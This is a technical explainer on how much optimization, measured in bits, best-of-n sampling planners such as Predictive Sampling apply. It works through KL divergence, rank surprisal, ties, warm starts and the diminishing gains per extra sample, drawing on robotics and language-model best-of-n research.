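# Counting the optimization in best-of-n planning: sample count, bits and repeated re-planning

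## What is best-of-n planning, and what is a bit of optimization?

Best-of-n planning is a way to choose actions for a machine such as a robot arm, a drone or a simulated animal. The planner draws n candidate sequences of actions at random, uses a model to predict where each one leads, and keeps the one with the best predicted result. The machine carries out the beginning of that sequence, and the planner then starts over from the machine's new state.

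A best-of-n planner picks one of n candidates, which settles at most log₂ n yes-or-no questions. A choice among eight candidates therefore amounts to at most three bits, and a choice among sixteen to at most four. Researchers who study optimization in the abstract also measure it in bits. Whether log₂ n is the amount of optimization the planner performs depends on how these planners work and on what a bit measures.

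### The control loop

Best-of-n planning belongs to a family of methods called model predictive control. *Predictive Sampling* (Howell, Gileadi and colleagues, 2022) traces the idea to the late 1960s and its first publication to 1978. Engineers have since used it in chemical and nuclear plants, in autonomous vehicles and for whole-body control of humanoid robots.

In the lecture slides *MPC Part I*, Jones, Borrelli and Morari (2015) explain the loop with a racing car. The aim is to minimize lap time without leaving the road or hitting other cars. The controller computes a minimum-time path from the car's current position, which gives it a series of planned control actions. It applies only the first action, then plans again from the position the car has actually reached. Because each new measurement corrects the plan, the controller can swerve to avoid a car that was out of sight around the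 corner. If it followed its first plan to the end, it would hit that car.

A few terms recur in all such controllers. The *state* is the description of the present from which the model predicts the future; for a robot it is mostly the positions and velocities of the joints. An *action* is a setting of the motors for one short time step. The model is a function f that takes a state x and an action u and returns the next state, f(x, u). Applied over and over to a sequence of actions, it yields a predicted path, and roboticists call such a simulated run a rollout. The number of actions in the sequence is the *horizon*, H. A cost function c(x, u) charges for whatever the designer dislikes at each step (a humanoid's head too low, say, or its joints moving too fast), and the sum of the charges along the predicted path is the *score* of the sequence:

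J = c(x₀, u₀) + c(x₁, u₁) + c(x₂, u₂) + …

The score is a cost, so the best candidate is the one with the lowest J.

Many controllers search for a low J using derivatives, which measure how the cost would respond to a small change in each action. A sampling planner tries candidate action sequences without computing derivatives, which helps when a foot striking the ground makes the cost jump. According to the robotics text *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026), each candidate takes one model evaluation per time step, so the number of evaluations in a round is the sample count times the horizon. The steps of one rollout have to run in order, but a computer can simulate the candidates in parallel because they are independent. The same text warns that a planner without derivatives still relies on its model, and can confidently pick a poor action if the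 prediction is wrong.

The candidates come from a *proposal distribution*, a probability distribution over action sequences. Pan, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid Feedback Sampling for Sample-Efficient Model Predictive Control*, require only that it be easy to sample from. A common choice is a bell curve around the current plan, with the same spread in every direction. Centring the proposals on the plan kept from the last round is called a *warm start*. Howell and colleagues report that it helps a great deal, because the planner only has to make small corrections for what has changed, and the search for a good plan is spread over many rounds. A warm start also makes each round's candidates depend on the plan kept from the round before.

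### Predictive Sampling, line by line

Howell and colleagues wrote Predictive Sampling as a teaching baseline for MuJoCo MPC, an open-source control program built on the MuJoCo physics simulator. It is about as plain as a best-of-n planner can get. It has two main settings, the number of rollouts N (the sample count n) and a noise scale σ, and it starts from the measured state x₀ and the current plan θ. One round has three lines:

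1. Draw N − 1 variations of the plan from a Gaussian distribution, the bell curve, with mean θ and standard deviation σ.
2. Add the unaltered plan θ to these, and simulate all N candidates from x₀.
3. Replace θ with the candidate whose total cost J is lowest.

The noise in line 1 is added to θ, which holds the motor settings at a few points in time. The program fills in the commands between those points with a curve called a spline. The humanoid in the paper has 21 actions to set at each moment, so three spline points give 63 numbers to vary, while a separate action for every step of the horizon would give about 500. Having fewer numbers makes the search space smaller, and the curve also smooths the motion. If a sampled setting falls outside a motor's limits, the program moves it to the nearest limit.

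Line 2 includes the old plan among the candidates, so the plan a round returns never scores worse under the model than the plan it started with. If no variation beats the old plan, the old plan stays, which is why *An Introduction to Zero-Order Optimization Techniques for Robotics* (2025) classes the method as a variation of greedy local search. Because the old plan is one of the N candidates, only N − 1 are random draws.

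These three lines run inside a control loop, which MuJoCo MPC splits into two processes. The planner measures the state, moves the spline points forward to the present time, runs one round and stores the new plan. Meanwhile the agent, at its own pace, reads the current action from the latest stored plan and applies it. The agent therefore carries out only the first part of each plan before the next one replaces it, and a faster planner makes that part shorter. In the published examples, a round took between 1 and 20 milliseconds.

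Those examples are all simulations on a single CPU. A humanoid gets up off the floor and stays standing when someone shoves it. A four-legged robot, the Unitree A1, walks over uneven ground and up a steep slope. A Shadow Hand, which is a robot hand with many joints, turns a cube to an orientation that the user sets. The settings were these:

| Task | Sample count | Spline points | Horizon (steps) | Noise scale σ |
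|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 10 | 3 | 23 | 0.125 |
| Quadruped | 10 | 3 | 35 | 0.25 |
| Hand | 10 | 6 | 25 | 0.1 |

Ten candidates is very few for a space of 63 dimensions, but it can be enough because the warm start puts all ten close to a plan that was already tolerable a few milliseconds ago. Ten points drawn at random from the whole space would be unlikely to include a good way of standing up. Small counts are still in use. *Leaning Over to Reach Far-Away Objects* (2026), a study of robots that brace themselves to reach, compares several sampling planners, including Predictive Sampling, with 20 rollouts each.

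Best-of-n planning has a better-known relative, model predictive path integral control (MPPI). *Finite sample guarantees of MPPI* (Lei, Nešić and Pu, 2026) lists applications in driving, flying and walking robots. MPPI also draws candidates and scores them, and like other controllers of this kind it executes only the first action of the resulting sequence before planning again. It differs in line 3, where it keeps every candidate and takes a weighted average. A candidate of cost J has a weight proportional to exp(−J/λ), where λ is the temperature.

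Howell and colleagues describe Predictive Sampling as "MPPI with infinite temperature", which reverses the usual convention. If three candidates have costs 1, 2 and 3, their MPPI weights at λ = 1 are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. At λ = 0.1 the lowest-cost candidate has more than 99.99% of the weight, and at λ = 100 each has about a third. Picking the single best candidate is therefore the limit of *zero* temperature, as Pan and colleagues state, while infinite temperature would give a plain average that ignores the costs. The phrase is correct if "temperature" means its inverse, and usage does vary. *Smooth Sampling-Based Model Predictive Control Using Deterministic Samples* (2026) calls MPPI's λ the "inverse temperature", while *Control of Legged Robots using Model Predictive Optimized Path Integral* (2025) calls it the temperature and notes that a lower value favours the best trajectory.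 For counting bits, the difference between the two methods matters more than the name. "One choice out of n" describes Predictive Sampling exactly, but it describes MPPI only loosely, because an average of ten plans is usually not one of the ten.

Predictive Sampling's inventors found it "surprisingly competitive" with the derivative-based planners in the same program, but wrote that they were introducing it "not because it is good, but because it is *not good*", as a lower bound for others to beat. Other planners have since beaten it. In *Robust and Efficient MuJoCo-based Model Predictive Control via Web of Affine Spaces* (2025), Predictive Sampling and three other sampling planners struggled to complete quadruped, balancing and humanoid walking tasks on which a planner with fast approximate derivatives did well, at up to four times the speed. Predictive Sampling is still a useful running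 example because it is simple, and everything it does to improve a plan happens in one comparison.

### What a bit measures

Picture a box with 16 slots and a marble that is equally likely to be in any of them. Someone tips the box so that the marble must end up in one of the four slots along the lower edge, again with equal chances. The possibilities have gone from 16 to 8 to 4. That is two halvings, and each halving is one bit. In general, cutting M equally likely possibilities down to m takes log₂(M/m) bits, and the answer need not be a whole number. Going from ten possibilities to one takes log₂ 10 ≈ 3.32 bits, somewhere between the three halvings that would deal with eight and the four that would deal with sixteen. (The pseudocode in the appendix of Howell and colleagues loops from 0 to N, which would make eleven candidates where the main text has ten. In bits the discrepancy is 0.14.)

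Bits can also be calculated from probabilities, with an event of probability p carrying −log₂ p bits. Before the tipping, the lower four slots had a chance of 4/16, or 1/4, which gives the same count of −log₂(1/4) = 2 bits.

Real planners seldom rule possibilities out so cleanly. They make some outcomes more likely and others less, and for that case there is a standard generalization, the Kullback–Leibler divergence or *KL divergence*. It compares an actual distribution P with a reference distribution Q:

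D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log₂ (P(x)/Q(x))

The formula takes the logarithm of how many times more likely each outcome x is under P than under Q, then averages these logarithms, weighted by the probabilities under P. An outcome that never happens under P adds nothing. For example, suppose a drone can pass a bar across its path in four ways. Q gives the probability of each way when the drone flies one of its candidate plans at random, and P gives the probability when it flies the plan with the best score.

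| Route | Q (random plan) | P (best-scored plan) | log₂(P/Q) | Contribution to D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over | 1/8 | 1/2 | 2 | 1 |
| Left | 1/2 | 1/4 | −1 | −0.25 |
| Right | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| Under | 1/8 | 0 | – | 0 |

The total is 0.75 bits. With natural logarithms instead of base 2, the unit is the *nat*, which is about 1.44 bits, so the same divergence is 0.52 nats. For the marble, P is 1/4 and Q is 1/16 on each of four slots, so every logarithm equals 2 and the formula gives two bits, as before.

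The divergence is never negative, although individual terms can be, and it is zero only when P and Q are the same. It also depends on which distribution comes first. Swapping P and Q in the table makes it infinite, because the random plan sometimes takes the drone under the bar and the best-scored plan never does. The formula doesn't include costs, so the divergence could be just as large if a programmer got a sign wrong and the planner kept its worst candidate every time.

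The number also means little unless the reference Q is specified. If Q is a drone that hovers on the spot, any flight counts as an infinite departure. A more sensible reference for a best-of-n planner is the same planner with line 3 disabled, so that it takes one of its n candidates at random. Both versions draw the same kind of candidates and differ only in whether they use the scores to choose one.

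Dovetail, a group that works on the theory of agents, says in its glossary entry *Optimization* that the terminology in this area has not settled. Dovetail measures optimization in bits whenever there is a probability measure over the states of a system, and reserves "optimization power" for optimization per unit of time, by analogy with power in physics. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky had earlier used "optimization power" to mean how small a target an outcome hits.

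### Selection inside control

Yudkowsky's measure prompted Abram Demski to argue, in *Selection vs Control* (2019), that people use "optimization" for two kinds of process and get confused when they treat them as one. His distinction fits this planner well.

In *selection*, a process evaluates many options and outputs one. Demski's example is simulated annealing, a search algorithm that constructs a possible solution, finds out how good it is and tries again, perhaps millions of times. Bad attempts waste only computing time. In *control*, the process gets only one attempt. A heat-seeking missile reads its sensors, adjusts its fins and flies one path, and each adjustment changes which paths are still open to it. *Control vs Selection*, a later post on the same theme, describes an imaginary device as the missile's counterpart under selection. The device can teleport its user to any point in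 space and back, so the user could find the target by visiting places and comparing them.

Selection and control call for different measurements. Demski points out that selection has an explicit space of options, so we can compare the output with a randomly chosen option. A controller's alternatives are counterfactual, so to say how small a target a guided missile hit, we first have to decide what it would have done without its guidance system, and there may be no single right answer.

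Demski also observed that the most powerful controllers people know how to build have a search inside them. A chess program is a controller because it has to play each game well and cannot take moves back. But it finds its moves by selection, examining many and evaluating each.

Best-of-n planning has the same structure. Within a round, the computer simulates all ten of the humanoid's candidate plans from the same state. Simulating one has no effect on another's score, and nine are discarded before the humanoid moves. The humanoid itself goes through a single series of states. If it falls, the next round starts from the floor, and the plans that would have kept it upright are no longer available. Each action changes what the next ten candidates can achieve, and because of the warm start, each choice of plan also changes which candidates are generated.

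The boundary between selection and control is not sharp, and Demski offers no formal definition. Demski considers several criteria, such as whether feedback is perfect or whether earlier choices affect later ones, and finds exceptions to them. Demski is inclined to think that the terms may describe two ways of analysing a system more than two kinds of system. That weaker distinction is enough here. We can judge the planner as a selector, by how good the candidates it picks are *according to its model*, or as a controller, by what happens to the robot. A reader who commented on the post pointed out that where the model does not match the world, a system can search hard for optimizing plans and optimize nothing outside itself.

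Measured by log₂ n, the humanoid's planner applies at most 3.3 bits of selection in one round and, if bits from successive rounds simply add, at most 332 in a hundred rounds. It remains to be seen whether they do add when each round starts from the plan the last one kept, and what we can infer about how well the humanoid stands from a total computed without looking at any costs.

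## How many bits does keeping the best of n candidates apply?

"Log n bits" is a common shorthand for several quantities with different values: the number of bits needed to name the chosen candidate, how far the choice shifts the distribution of plans, and how high the chosen plan ranks among everything the planner could have drawn. For ten candidates, these are 3.32, 2.02 and 4.23 bits respectively.

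The derivations are simplest when all n candidates are independent draws from one proposal distribution, Q. (Predictive Sampling differs slightly because one of its ten candidates is always the old plan.) Much of the mathematics comes from research on language models, where best-of-n means generating n answers to a prompt and keeping the one that a scoring model rates highest. Those candidates are texts instead of motor commands, and they are selected for the highest score instead of the lowest cost, but the counting is the same.

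### Naming the chosen candidate

Suppose a second computer has the same list of ten candidates but not their scores. The planner sends it a number from 1 to 10 to identify the plan to carry out. Because the candidates are drawn independently, the best one is equally likely to be at any position on the list, so the message carries the full log₂ n bits, the *count ceiling* for one choice.

It is a ceiling because the same number limits how much a planner can raise the odds of any kind of plan. Say one proposal in a thousand flips a drone upside down. A planner with ten candidates can pick a flip only if at least one of the ten is a flip, which happens in at most ten rounds out of a thousand, or 1% of the time, however the candidates are scored.

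Block and Polyanskiy (2023), in *The Sample Complexity of Approximate Rejection Sampling*, prove the general version in a few lines, as a step towards finding how closely one can imitate one distribution by choosing among samples from another. Take any set A of plans. Let Q(A) be the probability that a single draw falls in A, and P(A) the probability that the chosen plan does. Then

P(A) = Σⱼ Pr(candidate j is in A and the planner picks j) ≤ Σⱼ Pr(candidate j is in A) = n Q(A).

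So no plan becomes more than n times as likely as it was under the proposal distribution. In the earlier example of a drone passing a bar, selection raised the chance of flying over it from 1/8 to 1/2, so the planner must have compared at least four candidates. The KL divergence is an average of log₂(P/Q), and P/Q never exceeds n, so the divergence never exceeds log₂ n. The bound holds for any selection rule, including one that keeps the worst candidate.

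### How far the choice shifts the plans

Only the very best plans become anything like n times likelier. To see how the rest fare, give each plan a quantile u, the share of proposals that score worse than it does. A plan with u = 0.9 beats 90% of what the planner might draw. If scores vary continuously, so that ties never happen, the quantile of a single random draw is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The winner's quantile is below u only if all n candidates are below u, which has probability uⁿ. Differentiating gives the density of the winner's quantile:

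n uⁿ⁻¹

Balasundaram and Rameshwar (2026), in *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory*, find the same density in a worked example where the outputs are numbers distributed uniformly between 0 and 1.

A single draw has density 1 at every quantile, so n uⁿ⁻¹ is also the factor by which selection multiplies the probability of a plan at quantile u. With ten candidates, the best possible plan becomes ten times more likely and a plan at u = 0.9 about 3.9 times more likely, while a median plan becomes about fifty times less likely. Selection favors plans above about u = 0.77, which make up 23% of proposals and 92% of winners.

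The KL divergence is the average, over winners, of the logarithm of this factor:

ln(n uⁿ⁻¹) = ln n + (n − 1) ln u

All that remains is to find the average of ln u. For the winner, −ln u exceeds a number t when u is below e⁻ᵗ, which has probability e⁻ⁿᵗ. That is an exponential distribution with mean 1/n, so ln u averages −1/n, and

D(P‖Q) = ln n − (n − 1)/n nats.

For n = 10 this is 2.303 − 0.9 = 1.403 nats, or 2.02 bits.

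OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* (2022) uses this divergence to measure "how much optimization we have done", and explains why log n is a natural first guess. Keeping the best of n is roughly like taking a plan from the top 1/n of the distribution. For n = 10, a planner that always returned a random plan from the top tenth would apply exactly log₂ 10 bits. But in 35% of rounds, none of the ten candidates is in the top tenth, so the winners are spread over a wider range of quantiles and the divergence is lower.

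A sampler can apply the full log₂ 10 bits if it doesn't fix the number of draws in advance. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) analyses a sampler that keeps drawing until a candidate passes a threshold. If a share w of proposals pass, it needs 1/w draws on average and applies log₂(1/w) bits. With the threshold set at the top tenth, it averages ten draws and applies 3.32 bits, compared with 2.02 for the best of exactly ten. However, some rounds will take thirty or forty draws, which is a drawback for a robot whose motors need a command every few milliseconds.

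Either way, the number of candidates needed rises quickly with the number of bits. In tasks such as summarization, OpenAI's researchers had typically reached a divergence of around 10 nats with reinforcement learning before the true objective started to fall. OpenAI notes that best-of-n would need about 60,000 candidates to reach the same 10 nats (14.4 bits).

The count ceiling and the KL formula belong to one family. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, works out the Rényi divergence of best-of-n, a generalization of KL with an adjustable order α that puts more weight on the largest ratios as α rises:

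ln(nᵅ / (α(n − 1) + 1)) / (α − 1)

This approaches ln n − (n − 1)/n, the average log ratio, as α approaches 1, and ln n, the largest log ratio, as α goes to infinity. For ten candidates, α = 2 gives 2.40 bits.

### How high the winner ranks

Another way to count bits is by the winner's rank. If only one proposal in sixteen scores at least as well as the chosen plan, the plan gets log₂ 16 = 4 bits. In general, a plan at quantile u gets −log₂(1 − u) bits, its *surprisal*. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* defines Yudkowsky's measure as minus the log of the share of outcomes at least as good as the one achieved. Surprisal is the same measure, with the model's score replacing the preference and the proposal distribution replacing the count of all outcomes.

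The winner's average surprisal can be derived from the distribution for a single random draw. For one draw, 1 − u is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, so the surprisal, −ln(1 − u), exceeds t with probability e⁻ᵗ. It therefore has an exponential distribution with a mean of 1 nat. Better plans have higher surprisal, so the winner's surprisal is the largest of n independent draws from this distribution.

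Light bulbs make the largest one easy to calculate. Switch on n bulbs whose lifetimes follow the exponential distribution with a mean of one year. A bulb of this kind doesn't age, and however long it has been burning, it still has a year left on average. With n bulbs burning, the first failure comes after 1/n of a year on average. The next takes another 1/(n − 1) of a year, and so on until a single bulb remains, which lasts one more year. The last bulb therefore goes out after an average of

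Hₙ = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n

years. This sum is the nth harmonic number, and the winner's expected surprisal is Hₙ nats, or Hₙ/ln 2 bits. For ten candidates it is 2.93 nats, or 4.23 bits. Mroueh derives the KL formula by the same device, replacing the scores with exponential variables and taking their maximum.

This figure is higher than the count ceiling because it includes luck in the draw as well as selection. A planner that draws one plan and executes it has selected nothing, yet its expected surprisal is 1/ln 2 ≈ 1.44 bits. Half of all random draws land in the top half and score at least one bit, a quarter land in the top quarter and score at least two, and so on without limit. A planner with ten candidates might draw a one-in-a-million plan and score 20 bits in one round, although choosing among ten made that plan at most ten times as likely. Subtracting the 1.44 bits expected from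 a single random draw leaves 2.78 bits for the best of ten, which is still not the KL divergence.

Harmonic numbers also apply to a sampler that draws until a candidate passes. Beirami and colleagues show that if it stops at draw M, H₍M−1₎ is an unbiased estimate of its KL divergence in nats. Anyone running such a sampler can therefore estimate how much selection it applies by counting draws, without knowing what share of proposals pass.

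### Why the counts differ by near-constants

With continuous scores and independent candidates, the values in bits are:

| Sample count n | Naming the candidate, log₂ n | KL divergence from the proposal | Expected surprisal of the winner's rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.28 | 2.16 |
| 10 | 3.32 | 2.02 | 4.23 |
| 100 | 6.64 | 5.22 | 7.48 |
| 1000 | 9.97 | 8.52 | 10.80 |

From n = 100 to n = 1000 every column rises by about 3.3 bits, and the gaps between columns hardly move. The reason is that the share of proposals above the winner shrinks in proportion to 1/n. When n is large, this share is close to E/n, where E is a random number from the exponential distribution with mean 1. (The chance that the share exceeds t/n is (1 − t/n)ⁿ, which tends to e⁻ᵗ.)

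Substituting E/n into the formula for surprisal gives ln n − ln E. The average of −ln E is Euler's constant, about 0.577 nats, so for large n the average surprisal is about 0.83 bits above log₂ n. The logarithm of the factor n uⁿ⁻¹ is approximately ln n − E, and E averages 1, so the KL divergence is about 1.44 bits below log₂ n. All the randomness is in E, whose distribution does not depend on n when n is large, so doubling n halves the share above the winner and adds about one bit to each column.

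The choice of column matters much more for small n. Going from two candidates to ten multiplies the KL divergence by seven but doesn't quite double the expected surprisal.

### Ties and repeated plans

For several years, papers on language models gave ln n − (n − 1)/n as the exact divergence of best-of-n. Beirami and colleagues proved that for discrete outputs it is only an upper bound, and their simplest counterexample is a coin flip. The planning equivalent is a pass/fail score. Suppose the planner only checks whether a plan clears an obstacle, and half of all proposals do. With ten candidates it returns a failing plan only if all ten fail, which has probability 1/1024. If it breaks ties at random, all the passing plans gain by the same factor, so the divergence is

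(1023/1024) log₂(2 × 1023/1024) + (1/1024) log₂(2/1024) ≈ 0.99 bits.

The formula gives 2.02 bits. Extra candidates can barely help, because the planner already returns a passing plan almost every time, and selecting for a passing plan adds only one bit of divergence. At n = 1000 the divergence is still one bit, but the formula gives 8.52 bits.

The expected surprisal also drops, from 4.23 bits to just under one, because a passing plan now ties with half of all proposals. Only the number of bits needed to name the candidate stays the same, at 3.32, but most of those bits now identify which of several equally good plans the planner happened to take.

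The assumption that each output sits at a single quantile fails when outputs are discrete. A discrete output with probability q takes up an interval of quantiles, from some a to b = a + q, and best-of-n returns it with probability bⁿ − aⁿ. Selection therefore multiplies its probability by (bⁿ − aⁿ)/(b − a), the average height of the curve n uⁿ⁻¹ over that interval. This averaging turns the smooth curve into a step function. In the pass/fail example with ten candidates, a curve that climbs from 0 to 10 becomes two steps, at about 0.002 and 1.998. Averaging cannot increase the KL divergence, because x log x is convex, so the formula for the smooth curve is an upper bound for every such step function. Mroueh extends the bound beyond finite sets of outputs and shows that it is exact when scores are continuous and each output has its own score.

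The bound is looser when the same output is more likely to come up twice. Beirami and colleagues show that if no output has a probability above δ, the formula is too high by at most 2n(n − 1)δ nats. For ten candidates and δ = 1/100,000, that is a negligible 0.0018 nats. But when n times the probability of the best output is large, the error grows roughly as the logarithm of that product, without limit.

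The humanoid's planner should rarely produce repeated candidates or tied costs, because it draws 63 continuous numbers per candidate and adds up costs that vary continuously. Ties would be common if the cost only counted collisions.

### Estimating the divergence when the formula fails

Beirami and colleagues also propose an estimator for the discrete case. It needs only the sample count and ε, the probability of the winning output under the original distribution:

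dₙ(ε) = (1 − ε)ⁿ [ln n + (n − 1) ln(1 − ε) − (n − 1)/n] + [1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ] ln([1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ]/ε)

The second term treats the winner as the best possible output, a single step of width ε at the top of the staircase. The first term uses the smooth curve for everything below that step. In the pass/fail example, the estimator gives 0.991 bits when a plan passes, compared with an exact divergence of 0.989 bits. When ε is close to zero, the estimator reduces to the old formula.

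They first tested the estimator on distributions with 10 to 10,000 equally likely outputs. The old formula was accurate while n was well below the number of outputs. The exact divergence and the estimator both levelled off when n reached that number.

A harder test had five outputs. The best had a probability of 1 in 10,000, and the other four were equally likely. Until n is in the thousands, best-of-n mostly returns the second-best output, and the divergence is near two bits. At n = 100 it is 2.03 bits, while the old formula gives 5.22. The estimator's average followed the exact curve closely, but single estimates can vary a lot because they depend on whether the rare output appeared.

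The researchers then tried prompts on the nine-billion-parameter version of Gemma, an open language model from Google. They scored answers by likelihood in one experiment and by brevity in another. For a question such as "What is the capital of France?", which leaves little room for variety, the old formula gave too high a value even at n ≈ 20, while the estimator stayed close to a tighter upper bound. The researchers conjecture that the estimator's average never falls below the true divergence. Tens of thousands of randomly generated trials support this conjecture, but it remains unproven.

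The estimator needs an adjustment to handle tied scores in a planner. A plan made of continuous numbers has probability zero, so setting ε to the plan's own probability would give 2.02 bits even for a pass/fail score. If the planner breaks ties at random, ε should be the share of proposals that tie with the winner.

You can also count the bits from the candidates alone. Suppose k of the n candidates tie for best and the planner picks one of the k at random. Its choice narrows n possibilities to k, which is log₂(n/k) bits. If five of ten candidates pass, the choice applies one bit, and if all ten tie, it applies zero. *Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation* (Phan, Mackey and Alvarez-Melis, 2026) proves a more general bound, of which this is the limiting case. Its sampler picks a candidate at random according to a set of weights, and the sampler's divergence is at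 most the average of log n minus the entropy of the weights. In the pass/fail example, the average of log₂(n/k) is 1.08 bits, slightly above the exact 0.99. When every possible plan has the same score, the chosen plan has exactly the distribution of a random draw, so the choice applies no bits for any n.

The same bound covers planners that prefer good candidates without always taking the best. In the MPPI example with costs 1, 2 and 3, the weights at temperature λ = 1 were 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. A planner that picked one of the three at random with those weights would get 0.38 bits from that round by this count, against log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 for always keeping the best. (MPPI itself averages the candidates, so the figure doesn't carry over to it directly.)

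At a fixed temperature, adding candidates cannot increase the number of bits without limit. Phan and colleagues show that the divergence never exceeds that of the ideal distribution, which multiplies every possible plan's proposal probability by exp(−J/λ) and rescales the results. Their weight-based count can exceed this limit, but by less than one bit.

Keeping the best of n sometimes matches such a weighted distribution exactly. Balasundaram and Rameshwar prove that, for distinct scores, this happens only when the amount by which a random plan's cost exceeds the lowest possible cost follows an exponential distribution. If that distribution has mean m, the matching temperature is m/(n − 1), so the best of ten corresponds to λ = m/9.

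### When the old plan is one of the candidates

The natural comparison for Predictive Sampling is the *reference planner*, a version that ignores the scores and so keeps the old plan one time in ten. The count ceiling still holds with this comparison. The proof that no plan becomes more than n times likelier uses the sum of Pr(candidate j is in A) over all n candidates, which equals n times the reference planner's probability of choosing from A, even if the candidates come from different distributions.

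The KL formula does not survive it. Suppose the old plan is already so good that no variation ever beats it. The planner keeps it every time and the reference planner keeps it a tenth of the time, so the divergence is log₂ 10 = 3.32 bits, well above the 2.02 that the formula gives as a maximum. The plan has not improved at all, and naming the winner takes zero bits because the answer is always the same. (Measured against the bell curve alone, the divergence would be infinite, since a continuous distribution gives any exact plan a probability of zero.)

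If a shove has just made the old plan so bad that it never wins, the planner keeps the best of nine independent draws, while the reference planner still picks the old plan a tenth of the time. The factor at quantile u is then 9u⁸/0.9 = 10u⁸, and the divergence is log₂ 10 − (8/9)/ln 2 ≈ 2.04 bits, almost the same as for ten independent candidates.

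## How much better does a plan get with each further bit?

Going from ten candidates to a hundred raises the count ceiling by 3.3 bits, and so does going from a thousand to ten thousand. The second step takes a hundred times as many extra simulations and usually improves the plan less. The difference depends on the spread of costs among random plans and on how rare good plans are. We assume for now that the score is correct, meaning that a plan with a lower predicted cost works better.

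### The gain from each doubling

If a plan's cost is the sum of many small, loosely related terms, the costs of random plans roughly follow a bell curve. We can then measure the gain from selection as the number of standard deviations by which the best plan's cost falls below the average. A single random plan gains nothing on average. The best of two gains 0.56 standard deviations, the best of four 1.03, the best of eight 1.42 and the best of sixteen 1.77. Each doubling adds one bit to the ceiling, and these four bits add 0.56, 0.47, 0.39 and 0.34 standard deviations in turn.

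The best of 10 candidates gains 1.54 standard deviations on average, the best of 100 gains 2.51, the best of 1000 gains 3.24 and the best of 10,000 gains 3.85. Each further bit adds about 0.29 standard deviations between 10 and 100 candidates, but only 0.18 between 1000 and 10,000. Doubling the gain from 10 candidates takes nearly 600 candidates.

For large n the gain grows roughly as √(2 ln n), and a short argument shows where the square root comes from. Write G for the winner's gain and t for any positive number. The winner is one of the n candidates, so exp(tG) is at most the sum of exp(t × gain) over all of them. For a bell curve each term of that sum averages exp(t²/2), so exp(tG) averages at most n exp(t²/2). The exponential function is convex, which means that exp(t × average G) can't exceed the average of exp(tG). Taking logarithms and dividing by t gives

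average G ≤ (ln n)/t + t/2

The right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2 ln n), where it equals √(2 ln n). This is somewhat too high at practical sample counts, giving 2.15 for ten candidates and 4.29 for ten thousand, but it shows correctly how the gain grows. Since ln n is proportional to the number of bits, the gain grows roughly as the square root of the bits.

Other distributions of cost behave very differently. The table gives the winner's average gain, again in standard deviations, for four shapes.

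| Costs of random plans | n = 10 | n = 100 | n = 1000 | n = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform between a best and a worst value | 1.42 | 1.70 | 1.73 | 1.73 |
| Bell curve | 1.54 | 2.51 | 3.24 | 3.85 |
| Exponential tail of good plans | 1.93 | 4.19 | 6.49 | 8.79 |
| Power-law tail of good plans | 1.67 | 5.53 | 13.9 | 32.0 |

In the uniform case, the winner falls short of the best possible cost by 1/(n + 1) of the range on average. Each further bit about halves the shortfall, which is down to about 1% of the range after a hundred candidates. The exponential row comes from the light-bulb calculation, where the winner averages Hₙ and the mean and standard deviation are both 1, so the gain is Hₙ − 1. This is the only row in which each bit adds the same amount, about 0.69 standard deviations. In the last row, the share of plans that save more than s falls as 1/s³. Doubling n there multiplies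 the winner's average saving by about 1.26, so later bits add more than earlier ones.

So "performance improves with log n" holds only if the tail of the cost distribution has a particular shape, and most tails don't. A planner's costs usually can't go below zero, and Lei and colleagues assume this in their theory of MPPI, discussed below. A power law or an exponential can then describe the costs only over a limited range, so the gains must eventually level off. That may take a very large number of samples, though, because in a high-dimensional space almost no random plan comes near the lowest possible cost.

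### The price of a small target

Often the chosen plan only needs to land in some region of good plans, such as those that keep the humanoid from falling for the next second. If a share p of proposals lies in that region, hitting it takes log₂(1/p) bits, or an average of 1/p draws for the sampler that draws until a candidate passes. A planner with exactly 1/p candidates succeeds about 63% of the time, and one with three times as many succeeds about 95% of the time. Each further bit corresponds to a region with half the share of proposals and doubles the number of simulations.

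Suppose that the range of each of the 63 numbers in the humanoid's plan has a better half and a worse half, that a random draw is equally likely to land in either, and that the numbers don't affect each other. Getting all 63 to land in their better halves takes 63 bits, or 2⁶³ ≈ 9 × 10¹⁸ draws on average. A computer that simulated a thousand plans a second would need about 290 million years. Halving every range again would take another 63 bits.

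A random plan has an average of 31.5 of its 63 numbers in their better half, with a standard deviation of about 4. If we approximate this count with a bell curve, the best of ten candidates gets about 38 numbers right, and the best of ten thousand gets about 47. Ten candidates are therefore enough if 38 keeps the robot upright, but drawing ten thousand hardly helps if the task needs all 63.

Higher dimension also slows improvement near the best plan. A smooth cost rises there with the square of the distance from the best plan. In d dimensions, the share of proposals within distance r is proportional to rᵈ, so the share whose excess cost is below ε is proportional to ε^(d/2). The best of n reaches roughly the ε at which that share equals 1/n, so its excess cost shrinks as n^(−2/d). If a plan has two numbers to set, one more bit, or twice as many candidates, halves the excess cost. If it has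 63, one more bit removes about 2% of the excess, and halving it takes about three billion times as many candidates.

Both calculations assume a fixed proposal distribution, but p depends on that distribution, and a warm start can raise p enormously. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* concludes that, when the target region is tiny, drawing more samples is an inefficient substitute for using a good proposal, starting warm or describing the plan with fewer numbers.

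### Costs that multiply and costs that add

In *Selection Has A Quality Ceiling*, John Wentworth applies the same arithmetic to recruitment. Finding someone above the median in both mathematics and writing takes about two bits of search, and a recruiter who wants k bits must test about 2ᵏ people. Testing everyone on Earth yields only about 33 or 34 bits, however good the test is, so a job that requires more has no qualified applicant.

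Teaching someone two independent skills takes the time for one plus the time for the other. Training time therefore grows in proportion to the number of skills, while the number of candidates needed to find someone who already has them all grows exponentially.

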